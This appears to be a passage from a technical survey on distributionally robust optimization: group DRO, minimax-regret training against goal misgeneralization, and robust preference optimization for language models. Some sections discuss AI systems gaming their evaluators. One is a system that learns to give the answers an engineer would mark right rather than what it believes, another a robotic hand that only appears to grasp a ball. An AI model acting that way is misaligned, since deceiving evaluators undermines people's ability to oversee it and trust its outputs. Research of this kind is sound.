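Group DRO is probably less exposed to wrong labels, because a few of them have little effect on the average loss of a large group, though they can have a large effect in a small one. In the Waterbirds benchmark, three species of landbird are labeled as waterbirds. When Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) corrected these labels in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 94.1%, so some of its measured error had come from the wrong labels.

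### Shifts outside the uncertainty set

Even with correct groups and clean labels, group DRO covers only mixtures of the training groups. Suppose the groups are two domains, and the background matches the animal in 90% of images in one and 80% in the other. Every mixture of the two has a match rate between 80% and 90%, so a deployment setting with a rate of 70% is not covered.

Risk extrapolation extends the set by allowing negative weights. As Jo and colleagues describe it, the method replaces convex combinations of the groups, in which the weights are at least zero and sum to 1, with affine combinations, in which they only have to sum to 1. Weights of 2 on the second domain and −1 on the first give a match rate of $2\times80\%-90\%=70\%$. If no weight may be below $-\lambda$, the worst case over $m$ groups with losses $L_g$ is

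$$(1+m\lambda)\max_g L_g-\lambda\sum_g L_g.$$

The second term penalizes a model for having a low loss in the easier groups. Suppose $\lambda=1$, one model has losses of 0.2 and 0.4 in the two domains, and another has a loss of 0.45 in both. Group DRO selects the first model. Risk extrapolation gives the first a score of 0.6 and the second a score of 0.45, so it selects the second, even though that model does worse in both domains. This choice assumes that the difference between the domains will grow in deployment. If it doesn't, the method has reduced accuracy without any benefit.

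Extrapolation also goes only in directions in which the training groups already differ. If no domain has cows in snow, no set of weights will produce them. To allow for changes within groups, Jo and colleagues use a hierarchical uncertainty set:

$$\mathcal{Q}=\Big\{\sum_g q_gQ_g:\ q_g\ge0,\ \sum_g q_g=1,\ W_\infty(Q_g,P_g)\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big\}.$$

The weights $q_g$ can form any mixture, as in group DRO, but each group's distribution $P_g$ can now change to a nearby distribution $Q_g$. A bound on the Wasserstein distance $W_\infty$ between the two limits how far any example can move in the network's internal representation, and examples keep their labels. The limit is larger for groups with fewer examples $n_g$, because their training data are a less reliable guide to the group. In each training step, the algorithm shifts an example's representation in the direction that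 raises its loss, up to the limit, and then updates the weights and the model as in group DRO. Unlike the f-divergence sets of earlier DRO methods, which can only reweight existing examples, this set includes distributions with examples that are not in the training data.

Jo and colleagues tested it by changing the smallest group between training and testing:

| Change in the smallest group | Group DRO, worst-group accuracy (%) | Hierarchical set, worst-group accuracy (%) |
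|---|---|---|
| CelebA: blond men without glasses, then with glasses | 59.8 | 72.1 |
| Waterbirds: waterfowl on land, then seabirds on land | 91.7 | 93.7 |
| Colored digits: upright, then rotated by 90° | 65.9 | 71.8 |

On the standard version of CelebA, group DRO scored 89.3% and the hierarchical method 90.4%. The shift involving glasses therefore came with a drop of about 30 points for group DRO and 18 for the hierarchical method. The wider set helped, but choosing its radius $\varepsilon$ still requires guessing which changes will occur, and here the set was too small or the wrong shape to cover glasses fully. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar set for data from sources such as hospitals, where each source's population can change over time.

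A model can itself cause distribution shift. Group DRO covers such shifts if they change only the proportions of the groups, as when a lending model's decisions discourage one group from applying. It doesn't cover changes within a group, as when applicants learn which answers improve their chances of approval. A hierarchical set would cover these changes only if they stayed within the set's radius.

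### Comparisons with simpler training

These difficulties would matter less if DRO clearly outperformed simpler methods when the groups are right. The main alternative is data balancing, the equal sampling of groups that Sagawa and colleagues called upweighting. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* made the case for it in 2021, and later results mostly support it. The table combines the exact-group results of Zhou and colleagues with a comparison from *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which took most of its baseline figures from a 2023 benchmark.

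| Worst-group accuracy (%) | ERM | Balancing | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (Zhou and colleagues) | 40.1 | 86.8 | 86.1 |
| MultiNLI (Zhou and colleagues) | 70.8 | 67.0 | 77.9 |
| Tweets (Zhou and colleagues) | 34.3 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| Waterbirds (Park and colleagues) | 69.1 | 77.7 | 78.6 |
| CelebA (Park and colleagues) | 62.6 | 87.4 | 89.0 |
| MetaShift, an image dataset (Park and colleagues) | 82.6 | 85.6 | 85.6 |
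| Colored digits (Park and colleagues) | 30.9 | 72.2 | 73.1 |

Group DRO beat ERM every time, but it beat balancing by more than two points only on MultiNLI, where Sagawa and colleagues had also found a large advantage. Results differ between studies by much more than that. Group DRO got 78.6% on Waterbirds here and 91.4% in the original paper, so a small lead over balancing in any one study is weak evidence that group DRO is better.

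Starting from a better model also shrinks the problem. With a newer pretrained image model, Paranjape and colleagues got 90.2% accuracy on waterbirds on land with ERM and 97.7% with group DRO, a gap of 7.5 points. In the original comparison, group DRO's advantage on the worst group was about 28 points.

These benchmarks usually have enough minority examples to learn from, but Delzer and Bender made the task harder in their 2026 reproducibility study. Most of their training sets had 800 images, with as few as eight in the smallest group. The validation sets had two images from that group and proved too small for choosing settings reliably. They also tried to infer the group labels with a tool that clusters images by which regions influenced the classifier, but it had trouble with complex shortcuts and very small groups.

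In their tests, methods that use explanations of a classifier's decisions generally did better than group DRO and the other baseline. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. It edits an image until the classifier changes its answer, asks a teacher (a human expert or an unbiased model) whether the true label has changed, and adds the image to the training data if the label hasn't changed. The method can create minority examples where there were none, whereas group DRO can only reweight existing ones. But the teacher contributes knowledge that group DRO doesn't get. Bender also helped develop the method, so independent tests would be useful.

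In tests on unseen domains, the test data are not a new mixture of the training groups. Early standardized benchmarks, including DomainBed and WILDS, gave mixed results, and Delzer and Bender note that ERM sometimes matched or beat the specialized methods. The AGRO results were also mixed. Paranjape and colleagues trained models on MultiNLI and tested them on seven other sets of sentence pairs. They report an average improvement of 3% over ERM, but this is a relative figure, and the average gain was about 1.2 percentage points. More than half of that gain came from a single test set, and accuracy fell on two of the seven. Clustering the examples into groups lowered average accuracy by 3.9 points compared with ERM, and using the labels as groups lowered it by 1.4. On a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, AGRO raised accuracy from 38.1% to 41.8%, still below the 50% expected from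 random guessing.

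## Worst-case training for reinforcement-learning agents and language models

A classifier's loss on a group usually shows how much room it has to improve, because a perfect classifier would get every image right. An agent's score is harder to interpret, since some situations offer little or no reward to any policy. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, therefore trained agents to minimize their worst-case regret. Regret is the best return achievable in a situation minus the return the policy gets there. (Return is the total reward, with later rewards counting for slightly less.) The objective is

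$$\min_\pi\ \max_{P}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\big[V^*(s)-V(\pi,s)\big].$$

Here $s$ is a situation, such as one level of a game, and $V(\pi,s)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in it. $V^*(s)$ is the highest expected return any policy could get there, and $P$ can be any distribution over the available levels. This objective is DRO with regret as the loss. The worst distribution can put all its weight on the level with the highest regret, just as the worst mixture in group DRO is always a single group. In practice, a second algorithm, the adversary, searches for high-regret levels, and the agent trains on them.

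### Average return and worst-case regret

Suppose a mouse in a maze earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of the training levels. A mouse that always runs to that corner earns 1 in those levels and 0 in the remaining 1%. Its average return is 0.99, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average could produce this policy. But its worst-case regret is 1, the highest possible.

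Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two theorems that generalize this case. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\varepsilon$ the margin by which training may fall short of its objective, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. By the first theorem, which concerns ordinary training, if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, some policy pursues the proxy goal in every level and still comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return. If distinguishing levels then make up a share $\beta$ of deployment, and pursuing the proxy lowers the return by more than $C$ in each, this policy falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best return.

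The second theorem concerns minimax regret. If a policy's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible, its return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable under every distribution over the levels. This is because a policy that can see the whole level could in principle act optimally in each one, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and therefore on average over any mix of levels. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the mouse has to earn at least 0.99 in every level where 1 is achievable.

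The first theorem shows only that ordinary training could produce the corner-seeking mouse. The comparison also allows the same margin for both objectives, although one is harder to meet. If a policy's average regret in training is at most $\varepsilon$, its average regret in the distinguishing levels is at most $\varepsilon/\alpha$. Ordinary training that came within 0.0001 of the best average, a hundredth of that margin, would therefore rule out the corner-seeking mouse too. If the adversary can find the rare levels, it shows the agent more of them, so training doesn't need such precision. If it finds only a nearly worst distribution, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the shortfall.

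Training might also fail to get close to the minimum. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can favor a simpler policy over one with lower regret, and calls goal misgeneralization "arguably an example" of this.

### Why the worst return is a poor target

Group DRO compares raw losses, so its closest counterpart for agents would maximize the worst return and leave regret out. This goes wrong if some levels are impossible. Take three levels and two mice, one that seeks the corner and one that seeks the cheese:

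| Level | Best possible return | Corner-seeker: return | Corner-seeker: regret | Cheese-seeker: return | Cheese-seeker: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese behind walls | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both mice have a worst return of 0, so an objective based on the worst return gives them the same score, but their worst-case regrets are 1 and 0. Mislabeled images cause a similar problem for classifiers.

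Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents against adversaries that looked for levels with low returns. In a maze like this one, about 80% of the levels the adversary collected were unsolvable under most training mixes, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels with the cheese in the corner. The agents did badly even in ordinary levels, probably because they almost never received a reward to learn from.

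### Three mazes

The main experiments used three types of computer-generated maze. For each type, the researchers trained agents on ordinary levels mixed with a small share of distinguishing levels, then tested them separately on each kind of level. The last column gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels at which agents given ordinary training stopped misgeneralizing.

| Maze | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
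|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

Agents trained with smaller shares than these still did well in ordinary levels. In the distinguishing levels, they reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use, so they had kept their skills but pursued the wrong goal. In CoinRun, 2% had been enough, but Langosco and colleagues hadn't tried smaller nonzero shares.

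The share needed also depends on how prominent the proxy is. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input encoded the dish six times and the cheese once, which made the dish easier to learn. When the input encoded each once, even ordinary training was fairly robust at low shares.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training with two regret-based methods. Prioritized level replay stores the highest-regret levels it has found and trains the agent on them repeatedly. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to stored levels, such as adding a wall, and keeps the edited levels that have high regret. In the main experiments, these edits could create more distinguishing levels from existing ones but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

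Both methods require a value for the best achievable return in each level. The researchers tried calculating it exactly, which is possible in a small maze but rarely elsewhere, and estimating it as the highest return the agent had achieved in that level during training.

In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based version generalized correctly when distinguishing levels made up 1% of the underlying mix, a tenth of the share ordinary training needed. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. In almost every setting, the adversaries selected distinguishing levels at a higher rate than their share of the mix, which is the mechanism the theory predicts. Some agents still failed to reach the cheese in certain positions when the researchers moved it around a fixed maze.

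Regret-based runs took about twice as long as ordinary training, so the extra computing might have explained some of their advantage. To check this, the researchers extended ordinary training in Cheese on a Dish from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. When 0.1% of the training levels were distinguishing levels, the agent gradually stopped misgeneralizing. At lower shares, it remained less robust than agents trained with most of the regret-based methods for 200 million steps.

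The clearest failure was in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. Suppose the agent could open three chests in a level but has never opened more than one. If it opens one now, its estimated regret is zero, although it left two chests unopened. Such underestimates are more likely in the distinguishing levels, where chests are scarce and an agent rarely opens several by luck. The adversary therefore passed over the levels the agent most needed to train on. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) also finds that current regret estimates are inadequate for identifying the hardest levels, and proposes a replacement that performed better in its experiments.

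When training contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese to a random place. The designers therefore had to include an edit that varied the cheese's position, though they didn't need to know that the corner was the proxy.

### When training leaves the goal open

Abdel Sadek and colleagues state the two assumptions behind the guarantee. Once the adversary has found situations that distinguish the intended goal from other goals, designers must be able to train the agent in them, and the reward there must favor the intended goal.

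The first assumption is reasonable where a simulator covers most of what the agent will meet. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) analyze what can happen when the assumption fails. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. They prove that if a training method could output any agent that behaves optimally in such an environment, it may output one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. This result also applies to minimax regret, because the corner-seeking mouse has zero regret if the cheese is in the corner in every available level. It doesn't contradict the minimax guarantee, which covers only levels that the adversary can choose.

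An agent's behavior after ambiguous training then depends on other influences. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross, then offered them pairs of other objects. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, and shape usually mattered more than color. When they trained an agent on a second object, its earlier preferences often persisted. They didn't test worst-case training, but their results suggest that it might have to overcome a proxy goal learned in an earlier stage. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained each agent in a single stage, so their experiments don't test this possibility.

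The second assumption fails when the reward comes from people who can be fooled. If a robotic hand only appears to grasp a ball but its evaluator fully approves, its measured regret is zero, so an adversary looking for high regret would have no reason to select that situation.

Friedl and colleagues examine this problem for systems that answer questions. In their example, a human engineer marks an AI system's judgments about whether code is correct. If the engineer makes mistakes that the system can learn to predict, every system that earns the highest reward gives the answers the engineer would mark as right, even when it believes something else. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some on harder code later, training may produce either an honest system or one that predicts the engineer's marks, because both earn the highest reward until the harder code arrives.

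Worst-case training could even make the first case worse. An honest system loses reward wherever the engineer is wrong, so its measured regret is high on those examples. The adversary would select them, which would strengthen the pressure to agree with the engineer. The impossibility result applies to methods that treat agents as equal if they behave equally well in training, so a method that also used evidence about a model's internal workings might avoid it.

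### Preference data from several groups

Language models can fail in the same way as agents. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a model that does so in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. Reinforcement learning on questions with one label raised the model's accuracy on them from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on identical questions with another label fell from 40% to zero. Group DRO could respond to such a failure only if both labels appeared in training.

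Published uses of DRO in language models mostly address other problems. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, wanted to stop a model from serving the majority's preferences at the expense of smaller groups. They started from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers of which people preferred one. Group robust DPO (GR-DPO) applies the same loss to the worst-off group:

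$$\min_\pi\max_g\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D_g}\big[-\log\sigma\big(\beta h_\pi(x,y_w,y_l)\big)\big],$$

$$h_\pi(x,y_w,y_l)=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

Here $D_g$ is the preference data from group $g$, $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\pi$ is the model being trained, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of it from before this stage. $h_\pi$ measures how much more the preferred answer's probability has risen during training than the rejected answer's. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns this into a number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the scale. Each group's weight rises with its loss, much as in group DRO. Unlike in the earlier classifier experiments, the prompt also states the group, so the model can give different answers to different groups.

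The researchers first ran simulations with two groups. When the groups differed only in size, the robust method did slightly better than weighting the data by group size. When the groups were the same size but had different preferences, size-based weights made no difference, but the robust method still reduced the worst group's loss.

They then trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. The preferred answer was the country's most popular option, and the rejected answer was another option chosen at random. They used GR-IPO, a variant with a squared loss that discourages the model from becoming too certain of the preferred answers. Across five runs, GR-IPO had lower loss and higher accuracy on the worst-performing country than the same method without group weights, and the gap between countries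 narrowed.

This evidence concerns fairness between groups, not unintended goals. The method also protects only the groups in the data. It treats the majority answer in each country as the preferred one, whether the majority is 51% or 99%, so people who disagree with most of their compatriots gain nothing from it.

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, extend the uncertainty set to three levels: group proportions, the prompts within each group and the preference labels. They report that their method matches or outperforms standard and robust DPO methods under several distribution shifts. They aim for agreement with people's preferences after a shift, which does not determine what goal a model would pursue.

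### Reasoning and code

Other researchers use DRO to make models more capable. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) groups mathematics problems by how often the model has recently solved them, and updates the groups as the model improves. Weighting these groups by their losses raised the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts by a relative 9% to 13% across three model sizes.

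Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, reweight parts of an answer instead of groups of problems. Their starting point is Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), which uses preference data to reward each token, or word fragment, separately. The robust version works in three steps:

1. Divide each answer into at most eight spans, with cuts at tokens to which the model gave a probability below 5%.
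2. Average the training loss over the tokens in each span.
3. Shift weight toward the spans with the highest losses, within a limited distance from equal treatment of the answers, and update the model.

The researchers tried two measures of distance, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) and chi-squared divergences. They tested both on code with Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, and compared them with other training methods, including supervised fine-tuning on example solutions and a reinforcement-learning method called DAPO. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt on three benchmarks:

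| Training method | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTO | 87.8 | 60.6 | 37.8 |
| Robust RTO, chi-squared | 88.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 |
| Robust RTO, KL | 85.4 | 70.2 | 40.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 84.8 | 69.4 | 40.5 |
| DAPO | 86.0 | 62.6 | 40.9 |

The chi-squared version beat RTO on all three benchmarks, by only one problem out of 164 on HumanEval but by 8.4 points on MBPP. However, supervised fine-tuning matched the chi-squared version on MBPP and the KL version on LiveCodeBench, so much of the improvement may reflect weaknesses of RTO rather than a benefit specific to worst-case training.

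The researchers also trained Llama3-8B on 10,000 mathematics examples. The robust method scored 4.4 points higher than RTO on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, and up to 5.5 points higher on other tests, which included translated and reformatted questions. Training took about 16% longer. These experiments measure capability under changes in wording, language and difficulty, and none of them could show whether a competent model was pursuing an unintended goal.
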